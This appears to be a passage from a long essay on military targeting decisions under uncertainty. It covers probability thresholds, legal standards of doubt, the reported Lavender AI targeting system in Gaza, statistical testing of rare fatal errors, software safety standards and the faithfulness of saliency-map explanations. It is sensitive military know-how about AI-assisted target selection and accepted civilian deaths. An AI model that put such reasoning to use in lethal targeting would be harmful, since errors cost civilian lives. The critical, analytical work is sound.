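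Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and let other people weigh the consequences. This division of labour is attractive in the truck case, because nobody gave the engineers authority to weigh a farmer's life against a launcher. Rudner's answer was that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Douglas's slides add a practical difficulty, because the probability already depends on judgements about borderline cases. Jeffrey's argument is a good reason to give the officer a probability instead of a bare label, but it doesn't relieve engineers of responsibility for how they produced that probability. His division of labour also doesn't suit an autonomous weapon, because someone has to build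 in the threshold beforehand.

Another objection is that "higher stakes demand more evidence" is false as stated. If B and C both become ten times larger, the threshold, C / (B + C), doesn't change. A commander can fairly reply to a cautious lawyer that people will die whichever way the decision goes. Higher stakes raise the threshold only when they make a wrong strike worse relative to a right one. But they do make gathering evidence more worthwhile. In the example above, watching was worth 0.44B more than striking. If everything at stake is ten times larger, so is that advantage, while watching still takes the same ten minutes of drone time.

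Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, argues in *Sparing Civilians* (2015) that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, on the killer's evidence, that the victim was innocent. An officer who kills the farmer at 0.60 confidence wrongs him more seriously than one who kills him at 0.99. In *In Dubious Battle* (2018), Lazar considers whether killing should require a fixed standard of proof, like "beyond reasonable doubt" in a criminal trial. He thinks the obstacles to a fixed standard can't be overcome, and sees more promise in building moral constraints on killing into decision theory, for instance by giving extra weight to the wrong of killing an innocent person.

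*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, 2006) describes one obstacle to setting a probability threshold. Suppose a rule permits a strike on a truck if the probability that it is a launcher is at least 0.95, and two unrelated trucks each have a probability of 0.96. The rule permits each strike. But the probability that both trucks are launchers is only about 0.92, so a decision to strike the pair fails the same test. With 100 such trucks, the probability that at least one belongs to an innocent person is about 0.98. A rule for single strikes therefore can't settle whether a campaign of strikes is acceptable.

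### Doubt, reasonable belief and near certainty

Additional Protocol I sets a fixed rule for cases of doubt. Under article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Under article 52(3), an attacker who doubts whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a place of worship, home or school, is contributing to military action must presume that it is not.

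Neither article defines doubt. If any doubt ruled out an attack, the officer could hardly ever attack, because p never reaches 1. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that it understood article 50(1) to apply only where substantial doubt remained after the commander had assessed the available information. That reading makes the rule workable but leaves "substantial" undefined.

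In 2003, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges held that nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and on the information the attacker has, that the person is a combatant. To convict, the prosecution has to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the target was a combatant. The potential target gets the benefit of the doubt before a strike, but the accused officer gets it at a criminal trial, so an acquittal doesn't establish that the officer had enough evidence to fire.

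The United States, which has not ratified the protocol, long resisted a presumption. *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, published on Articles of War, a law site run from West Point, recounts that the US military's Law of War Manual in 2016 rejected the idea that customary law contained one. The concern was that a presumption might require more certainty than war allows. The 2023 revision reversed this position. As quoted in the article, it requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" otherwise.

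A military lawyer and former combat soldier complained in the Articles of War series that the new text sets no precise standard for overcoming the presumption. The complaint is fair, since information can "indicate" something weakly or strongly. When it released the revision, the U.S. Department of Defense stressed that commanders may still act quickly on good-faith assessments. Under the revision, the officer with two minutes starts by presuming the truck is a farmer's, but how much evidence it takes to overcome that presumption remains open.

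According to Breeze (2023), in *Written evidence submitted to UK Parliament Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee*, American forces have required "positive identification" since the late 1980s, which means reasonable certainty about the target. In May 2013, President Obama approved a stricter policy for strikes on terrorism suspects outside the United States and outside areas of active hostilities. It required near certainty both that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants.

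This was policy, so a later president could change it without Congress. In 2017 the first Trump administration lowered the standard for the target's presence to reasonable certainty. It kept near certainty about civilians as the default but allowed exceptions, and the *New York Times* reported in 2021 that the rules for some countries required only reasonable certainty for adult men. President Biden restored the stricter standards in 2022. In February 2025, CBS News reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had eased the limits on such strikes.

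### Whether the law should state a number

None of these standards contains a percentage. They are meant for people who combine an informant's story, a shape on a video and the time of day, and nobody can count how often that combination turns out right. Whether a decision is reasonable also depends on more than probability. An officer who is 95% sure but ignored a radio call from a unit beside the truck may be less reasonable than one who is 90% sure and checked everything they could. Breeze describes the imprecision of the duty to take feasible precautions as both a strength and a weakness, because the duty can adapt to new technology but sets no clear threshold for how much intelligence is enough.

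The best argument for stating a number is that software already uses one. If the law doesn't set the alert threshold, an engineer or an intelligence officer chooses it in private. People could debate a published figure beforehand and compare it with results afterwards, and allies could share it. Breeze recommends an agreed "intelligence standard" for targeting, preferably an international one, partly because forces that fight together currently apply different tests. She doesn't ask for a percentage, but she wants legal duties in a form that developers can build into a system.

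A legal minimum of 0.95 would mean little if suppliers could meet it with uncalibrated scores. The minimum would also be too strict for some strikes and too lax for others, because B, C, D and L vary between strikes. Officers might treat it as permission to stop checking and to get one strike in 20 wrong.

A standard stated in words doesn't prevent false confidence either. Breeze describes an American strike in 2010 in Takhar, Afghanistan. Analysts tracking a telephone came to believe that its user, Zabet Amanullah, was a Taliban leader named Mohammed Amin using an alias. The strike hit an election convoy and killed ten people, according to a local official. The NATO-led force remained certain that it had hit the right man, but outside investigators concluded that the analysts had mistaken two people for one. A rule requiring near certainty probably wouldn't have saved Amanullah, because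 the people who decided to strike felt certain. He had led a public life, so an internet search might have saved him.

These objections are strong arguments against one universal percentage, but much weaker arguments against a rule that a force using scores must record the threshold it chose, the evidence that the scores are calibrated, and why it thinks that threshold is high enough.

### Lavender

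*‘Lavender’* (April 2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, described a case in which such a threshold reportedly helped decide who would die. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the reporters about a system that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, they said, it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, staff checked several hundred of the people it had selected and judged it 90 per cent accurate at identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

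The Israeli military denies this. In its 2024 reply to the *Guardian*, it said that the system was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that the military used no artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who was one, and that analysts must verify every target independently. Human Rights Watch (2024) found evidence that casts doubt on the denial about prediction. In a 2023 presentation, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. But the presentation can't show how officers used the tool in the war, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders can't fully verify the reported claims without access to the systems.

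If the reported figures are right, the 90 per cent already accounts for the low base rate of militants in the population, unlike the figure for the trucks on the village road, because staff drew the sample from people the system had marked. But the 90 per cent refers to affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil government. Affiliation is broader than membership of the armed wing, and of the two, only membership of the armed wing makes someone a lawful target. One source said that the training data had included civil defence workers under the label "Hamas operative", which is the kind of early choice Douglas had in mind. The source thought this made the system more likely to select civilians.

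The rating may never have been a probability. The tool Human Rights Watch describes learned from a set of suspected militants and a much larger group of unlabelled people. A model trained this way measures how closely a person resembles those suspects. To convert resemblance into probability, engineers need to estimate how many militants are in the unlabelled group, which is the base rate the system was supposed to help discover.

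An error rate of 10 per cent means that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly on a target list, even though "90 per cent accurate" sounds like praise for a machine. The error rate comes from a sample, so it is uncertain. If staff checked 300 people, its 95 per cent range runs from about 7 to 14 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people wrongly marked. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the military attacked.

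The average also hides differences between people on the list. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20,000 people have high ratings and 95 per cent of them are militants, while the other 17,000 have lower ratings and 84 per cent of them are. The list as a whole is 90 per cent accurate. A commander with a threshold of 0.90 could approve the first group but not the second, which contains 2,720 of the 3,720 errors. The formula has to be applied to each person, or at least to each level of rating, because the average can meet the threshold even when many people on the list do not.

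A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and described constant pressure from above to find more. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, an interview about their legal analysis of Lavender, conclude that the military fitted its targets to the bombs and aircraft available. They rely heavily on the same journalism, so their account doesn't independently confirm the facts. A shortage of bombs can justify a threshold above C / (B + C), because a bomb used on a doubtful target is unavailable for a better one. A surplus removes that reason and returns the threshold to C / (B + C), but it can't justify going lower, because spare bombs and aircraft don't make a wrong strike less bad.

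The human check could hardly have made up for a lower threshold. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the person was a man. By his account, the most common error arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man, which this check could not catch. Another source defended the practice by saying that war leaves no time to investigate every junior militant. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, they take about 6,200 hours, which 100 analysts working eight-hour days could finish in eight days. Nobody outside the military knows how many analysts it could spare or how much ten minutes would have revealed, but without such figures, the claim that there was no time does not establish that longer checks were not feasible.

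Civilians may have been in more danger from being near a target than from being mistaken for one. Sources told +972 Magazine that the army struck marked men at home, usually at night, and at first accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Among 100 marked men, an error rate of 10 per cent means ten mistaken targets, while a limit of 15 allows up to 1,500 other deaths. (Woodcock and Rehak treat 1,500 as a minimum, but it is a maximum.) One source called the junior men "garbage targets" because they mattered so little. In the terms used earlier, B was small and D could be very large, so many of these strikes would have been unjustifiable even if Lavender had never made a mistake.

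The military also disputes the limits. Its latest reply, on 1 October 2026, was to *NAZA*, a documentary featuring 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff. Yuval Abraham, who wrote much of the earlier reporting, co-directed the film. Its title is a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, according to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026). Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026) reports the military's claim that the film confused permission to kill a set number of civilians with thresholds above which a more senior commander must approve a strike. The military says the real thresholds were much lower than the film claims, but gives no figures.

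Some militaries have set thresholds for the number of civilians a strike is expected to kill. In 2021 an American general told a defence magazine that, in the campaign against Islamic State, he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. A *New York Times* investigation found that Israeli officers could risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike, according to Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026).

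The military's position on Lavender has also shifted in emphasis. In 2024 it denied using any system that predicts who is a militant. In its 2026 reply, reported in Fabian's *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*, it says that artificial intelligence has never "independently selected targets" and that Lavender assists analysts. A system that rated people and left the formal decision to an officer would fit the 2026 statement. The military also says the film's interviewees mostly saw only the early intelligence stages of a longer process. That could explain why they didn't see later checks, but it doesn't show that those checks caught the errors.

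Casualty figures can't establish how accurate Lavender was. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a 2025 investigation with Local Call and the *Guardian*, reported that Israeli military intelligence had listed about 8,900 militants as certainly or probably dead by May of that year, when Gaza's Health Ministry counted 53,000 dead. The military didn't dispute the figures at first but later called them incorrect. The 83 per cent is not Lavender's error rate, because it includes families killed beside a correctly identified man and people killed in attacks that had nothing to do with the system. The count of militants also omits fighters whom the army couldn't identify by name.

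The same database could allow a better test. It reportedly names 47,653 people whom the military considers active militants, based on documents captured from the armed groups. If the military still has Lavender's lists from late 2023, it could check how many of the marked people appear in those documents at each rating level. No one has published such a comparison. It would cover thousands of people instead of several hundred, although the documents may be incomplete and the reporters could not verify them.

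## Showing by tests that fatal errors are rare

A check of several hundred people can reveal an error rate of 10 per cent, as the reported check of Lavender did, but it can't show that an error happens only once in 10,000 cases. In the earlier truck example, where one truck in 100 is a launcher, the software can mislabel no more than about one ordinary truck in 10,000 if 99 per cent of its flags are to be right. If only one truck in 1,000 is a launcher, the limit is about one in 100,000.

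### The rule of three

Testers can run the software on ordinary trucks and count how many it flags as launchers. Let r be the true rate of such errors. If the trials are independent, so that an error on one truck makes an error on the next no more or less likely, the chance of getting through n trucks without an error is (1 − r)^n. For 95 per cent confidence, the testers find the value of r at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

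(1 − r)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so

r ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians' "rule of three" lets testers claim, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 1 in 100 after 300 trials without an error. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 such trials.

One error raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the testers need about 47,000 trucks to make the same claim. They should fix the size of the test beforehand, because a supplier who can keep adding trucks until the figures look good will eventually get some bad systems through. Good systems can also fail the test, since software with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, has a 26 per cent chance of at least one error in 30,000 trials.

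### Aircraft software and driverless cars

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, argues that tests can't establish the reliability of the most critical aircraft software. Its example is a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

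They also considered whether testers could extrapolate from how much a program improves as programmers remove bugs. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. The truck software partly fits this description. A computer that takes a tenth of a second per picture could classify 30,000 stored pictures in under an hour. But testers also have to check whether each answer is right, and finding 30,000 different trucks whose loads are known could take years.

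Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years, and safer cars would need even longer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish the fatality rate before cars went on sale, although a few million miles could be enough to establish the rate of injuries or ordinary crashes.

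Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, has since tested that conclusion on public roads. Quartz (2026) reports that its cars had covered more than 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the 1.09 that RAND used. The cars also drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance.

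Tests can show a difference in less severe harms sooner because these are more common. In June 2026, Waymo reported 86 per cent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a statistically significant difference. Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 30 per cent chance of having none, so even a clean record on the worst crashes would prove little. These figures are Waymo's own. The IIHS, an insurers' research body, separately examined about 50 million driverless miles and stated its conclusion in the title of its report, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

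For a targeting system, a false alert that nobody acts on is the equivalent of a minor crash. These alerts are worth counting but may be a poor guide to fatal errors. An officer will easily reject an alert for a tractor but may believe one for a truck carrying pipes, so the software could raise far fewer false alerts for tractors without causing fewer deaths.

### Evidence from before the test

RAND's method uses no evidence about the car from before the first test mile. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) also counts earlier evidence. In its example, the assessors start 90 per cent confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and the calculation makes the least favourable assumption about the remaining 10 per cent. They then need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. If they start with only 10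 per cent confidence, they need 476 million.

The same method works for the trucks. Suppose the assessors are 90 per cent confident, before the test, that the error rate is 1 in a million or better. That is odds of 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence is odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to roughly double the odds. This takes about 7,500 trucks without an error. Assessors who start at 10 per cent confidence need about 52,000, which is more than the rule of three requires.

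The assessors need a good reason for the 90 per cent, though. A car can have a simple backup that brings it to a safe stop, and engineers can verify that backup by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues have this kind of evidence in mind. A weapon can also have simple limits on the area and hours in which it may fire, but within those limits it can still mistake a pipe for a launch tube. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by one of the study's researchers, says that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on prior confidence.

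Simulation can also reduce the test mileage. Researchers have steered simulated traffic towards dangerous situations around a real test car, which made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Testers then have to correct for the extra dangerous situations. If half the simulated trucks carry covered pipes, but only one real truck in 200 does, each error involving those trucks must count for a hundredth as much. The correction relies on testers knowing the real frequency and on the software responding to simulated tarpaulins as it would to real ones. States have also argued about realistic simulations at the United Nations.

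### Standards that grade the work by severity

Ashmore, of the British defence laboratory Dstl, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to explicitly require a reliability figure, and a supplier who only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Most software safety standards instead require more careful work when the possible harm is worse.

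IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. At level 4, the strictest, a safety function that acts only on demand must fail dangerously less than once in 10,000 demands, on average. Level 1 allows up to one failure in ten. These limits apply to the whole safety function. For the software within it, engineers mostly follow methods the standard prescribes for that level.

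DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has five levels and gives no failure rates. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. Developers have to meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. At level A, they must show that each condition in the code, such as "altitude is below 500 feet", can change the outcome of the decision it belongs to.

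The standard for cars, ISO 26262, also takes the driver into account. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how easily somebody can control it (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*).

The US military standard MIL-STD-882E (2012) applies a similar idea to weapons. For hardware, engineers combine the severity of an accident with its probability. For software, they replace probability with the degree of control the software has, because it is hard to determine how likely a single software function is to fail. Severity and degree of control together give a criticality index, in which 1 calls for the most work.

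| Control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nobody and nothing can step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant: a person completes the command, and independent safeguards exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: the software informs a person's decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
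| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

To place the truck system in this table, engineers start with the accident, which is the unintended death of a farmer. Any death counts as catastrophic, so the first column applies. (A bus with 40 passengers would go in the same column.)

The engineers then decide how much control the software has. If the drone fires by itself and nobody can stop it, the software belongs in row 1. If a supervisor can watch the engagement and has time to abort it, row 2 may apply. Both rows give an index of 1, so adding a supervisor doesn't reduce the work.

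The version in which an officer approves each strike is harder to assign to a row. A supplier could argue for row 4, with an index of 3, because the software only informs a decision. An assessor could answer that the officer has two minutes and sees little besides the label, so the software has much more influence than row 4 implies. Row 3, with an index of 2, fits if there are independent safeguards, such as a second sensor or a unit that can see the road. If there are none, treating the system like row 2 seems safest, although that row's wording doesn't fit well, because here the officer prevents the death by doing nothing.

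The choice of row determines how much analysis engineers must do. At index 1, they must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they can omit the analysis of the code, and at index 3 the analysis of the design as well. If they leave required work undone, the programme must record the risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2 or medium for index 3, and a responsible official must decide whether to accept it. A supplier who puts the truck software in row 4 can therefore skip the design and code analysis on the assumption that an officer will catch the software's mistakes, though nobody has to measure how often officers do so.

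### Why these methods fit learned systems badly

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, points out that instructions determine what conventional software does, whereas a learned system's behavior depends mainly on data. Code analysis is therefore less effective for learned systems. A typical image classifier runs nearly the same instructions for every picture, so a single photograph can exercise almost all of them. An engineer who reads the code line by line won't find the mistake about pipe trucks, because it lies in millions of learned numbers.

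The rule of three assumes that future trucks will resemble the ones in the test. Davidovic and Regan, in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, argue that a weapon may need new tests for each new environment, and that nobody has a clear definition of "new". For example, it is unclear whether a valley with the same roads but different farm machinery would count. It is also unclear what to test, because the same recognition program might steer a tank and select targets, or pass its output to a second program that ranks them. Its results also depend on how well its operators are trained. Davidovic and Regan want tests to continue throughout a weapon's life, with forces introducing it gradually and only within defined limits. They argue for this without presenting test results.

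An enemy can make the problem worse by looking for patterns that fool the software. If a certain pattern of mud and shadow causes an error on one truck in 10,000, the error rate will rise once the enemy starts painting that pattern on trucks.

Trials are also seldom independent. A drone might film 300 trucks and save 100 frames of each, which gives 30,000 pictures. If the system gets either all the frames of a truck right or all of them wrong, the testers have only 300 independent trials, and a test with no errors shows only that the error rate is below 1 in 100. The usual correction is to divide the number of pictures by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per truck and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 pictures count as about 600 independent trials.

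Salako and Muhammad calculated how confident assessors can be when they merely suspect that trials are linked. In their worst-case analysis, confidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 100 rose at first as trials without failures accumulated, then fell towards zero, because a very long run without failures may come from a long spell of easy conditions. A million trucks filmed in dry summer weather could reassure a commander less than a smaller number filmed throughout the year.

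They mainly study records that don't distinguish false positives from missed targets. Analysts with only a combined error count sometimes reached much more optimistic conclusions than analysts who knew which kind of error had occurred, even using a method designed to be cautious. In one case, offsetting a single error took about 1,000 times as many further clean trials once analysts accounted for its type. Under weaker assumptions about what the system could achieve, no number of clean trials would restore confidence. In the truck example, one kind of error kills a farmer and the other lets a launcher fire, so a combined error rate would be of little use to a commander anyway.

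Somebody also has to establish the truth about each case. Salako and Muhammad give the example of an automated car that brakes and doesn't crash, which doesn't show that braking was necessary. Similarly, if the officer spares a truck, it may drive away without anyone learning what it carried.

### Retesting after an update

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that tests support a claim about reliability only if they used the version of the software that the claim is about. Engineers retrain learned systems to correct errors and to keep up with an enemy who changes camouflage, and strictly, the 30,000 trials must be repeated after each retraining.

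Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the evidence from one version of a car could carry over to the next. Suppose the first version has completed its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million. If they are 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, well over twice what the first version needed. The last figure is so high because the assessors began with strong evidence about the first version's design, but know only that the second is probably no worse.

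Running both versions of the truck software on the same stored pictures is an easy way to look for new errors. The test becomes less informative with repetition, because engineers who keep correcting the software against the same 30,000 pictures will end up with software tailored to those pictures. A military that expects frequent updates therefore needs a supply of pictures that the developers have never seen.

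The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires developers to retest the weapons after changes, including those that result from machine learning. The pace of updates may make this difficult. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that aims to put new commercial models into military use within 30 days of their public release. That goal mainly concerns general-purpose models rather than the image software in a weapon, but such models could summarise reports about a target, and a month is a short time to test them for that.

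### Military testing in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon now has fewer people to check this work independently. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee tests of weapons in realistic conditions and report the results. In December 2024, the office issued a manual on testing autonomous systems and systems that use AI. In May 2025, Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and the change would save more than $300 million a year. Testing continues because the armed services run most of the tests. But they also want the weapons, and the office has fewer people to question a weak test plan or tell Congress about a poor result.

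Public figures on target recognition are scarce, and some of the best known come from officers speaking to reporters. In 2021 an American general described an experimental Air Force program to *Defense One*. Engineers had trained it on images of a single missile taken by one sensor at a slant, then gave it images of several missiles taken by another sensor from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time but indicated a success rate of about 90 per cent. In February 2024, *Bloomberg* reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, the Pentagon's main image-recognition system. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. Newer versions may do much better, but these error rates are far above one in 10,000.

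The Dutch study of camouflaged vehicles is more informative because it describes its pictures and methods. But even a perfect score on all 303 test photographs, counting each as an independent trial, would have shown only that the error rate was below about 1 in 100.

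## Kinds of explanation and whether they are true to the system

A test with too few pictures can miss a rare error, but an explanation might still expose its cause. If the truck software learned to recognise launchers partly by the dirt roads beneath them, an accurate explanation of a single label could reveal that without 30,000 trials. Engineers can produce several kinds of explanation for the truck, and each answers a different question.

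| Kind | What the screen might show | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | "Load longer than 5 metres and more than three axles: missile launcher" | What rule produced the label? |
| Heat map | The picture, with the cylinder coloured red | Which parts of the picture affected the score? |
| Nearest training examples | Three training photographs of launchers | Which known vehicles does this one resemble, by the model's measure? |
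| Counterfactual | "Without the cylinder, the label would be 'other truck'" | What change would alter the label? |
| Source list | A radar track, an intercepted call and a drone video | What information went into the output? |
| Written reasoning | A paragraph arguing that the truck is a launcher | What argument supports the output? |

### How engineers produce them

A readable model needs no separate explanation. To build one for trucks, engineers describe each truck by a few measurements, such as the length of its load and its number of axles, and a program searches for a short list of if-then rules that fits the training trucks. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a search that minimises the share of errors plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate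 by at least one percentage point. An officer can read the resulting rules in seconds. But if a neural network measures the load from a picture, the rules depend on numbers that nobody can trace.

The simplest heat maps use the gradient, which measures how much the score for "missile launcher" would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, takes the gradient at one of the network's last layers instead of at the pixels, so it highlights coarser patches of the image. Another method, integrated gradients, starts from a blank picture, fades in the real one in small steps and adds up each pixel's effect along the way.

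The network converts each picture into a list of numbers. To find the nearest training examples, software looks up the training pictures whose lists are most similar to that of the new picture. It usually does this after the classification, so the resemblance may not be the reason for the label. To produce a counterfactual, software searches for the smallest change to the input that gives a different label. Which change is smallest depends on how the engineers measure change. If the change removes the cylinder from a photograph, the software also has to invent what was behind it.

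A source list comes from a log of what the system retrieved. Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues (2019) note in *AI Enabling Technologies* that modern decision-support systems combine sensor feeds with analysts' reports, social media, chat and other documents. The list shows the officer what went in, but not how much each item mattered.

A language model generates its reasoning as text, then generates an answer from both the question and that text, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But the answer can also depend on something in the question that is missing from the reasoning, such as an officer's remark that a truck "looks like a launcher".

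### Testing for faithfulness

A convincing explanation may not be faithful to what produced the output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) sets a demanding standard for images, requiring a faithful explanation to identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. A heat map centred on the cylinder looks right because an officer would look there too, whether or not the map is faithful. If a faithful map is centred on the road instead, it looks wrong, but the testers have found a serious fault in the system.

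To test whether an explanation is faithful, a tester usually changes something and runs the software again. To check the counterfactual, the tester removes the cylinder from the picture and sees whether the label changes. To check the source list, the tester withholds one report at a time. If the output stays the same without the radar track, the track wasn't necessary, although it may have duplicated another source. Training examples are harder to check, because the most direct test is to retrain the model without them.

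Testers check heat maps with deletion and insertion tests. In a deletion test, they cover the highlighted parts of the picture, starting with the most important, and record how quickly the system's score falls. In an insertion test, they start from an empty picture and restore the parts in the same order. If the map is faithful, the score falls or recovers sooner than it would with parts chosen at random.

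### What researchers found about heat maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran more basic tests of these heat maps, which are technically called saliency maps. They replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. A map that hardly changes in these tests can't be explaining what the original network learned.

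Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes and has learned nothing. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative values became scrambled almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the test picture stayed visible, so a person judging by eye could have taken the map for a genuine explanation.

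Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the maps for trained and untrained networks looked alike partly because of the pictures used. When a picture contains a single centred object, even an untrained network may respond mostly to that object. They therefore made pairs of pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the untrained one. They concluded that the original check could fail a method unfairly and that, with better pictures, it might be too weak to tell methods apart, so passing it is only a minimum requirement.

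Later comparisons measured faithfulness more directly, but their results depended on the method of measurement. Poolpol and colleagues tested seven kinds of heat map on software that looks for lesions in breast scans. When they covered regions with black, even the best map scored 0.346 in the deletion test, hardly better than a random order at 0.355 (lower is better). When they instead removed the regions from the network's calculations, the best maps scored 0.336 and a random order 0.512. The black patches had probably made the scans so unfamiliar that the software's confidence collapsed wherever the patches were. In scans with a malignant lesion, most of the maps highlighted the lesion, yet their scores differed widely. The software was right on only 57 per cent of 116 test cases, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to better models. Testing a military system by blotting out parts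 of its pictures could produce similarly misleading results.

Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, found a trade-off between faithfulness and stability in maps for software that outlines objects, which people could not see by looking at the maps alone. Newer methods search directly for the regions that matter. *PhaseWin* (2026) can look for evidence of the correct label after the model has chosen a wrong one, so an investigator could use it to find which parts of the picture pointed to "pipe truck". On one widely used image model, its insertion score was more than double that of an older method that hides regions at random. But searching for regions with a large effect on the score is nearly the same as what the insertion test does, so such a method should be expected to do well on it.

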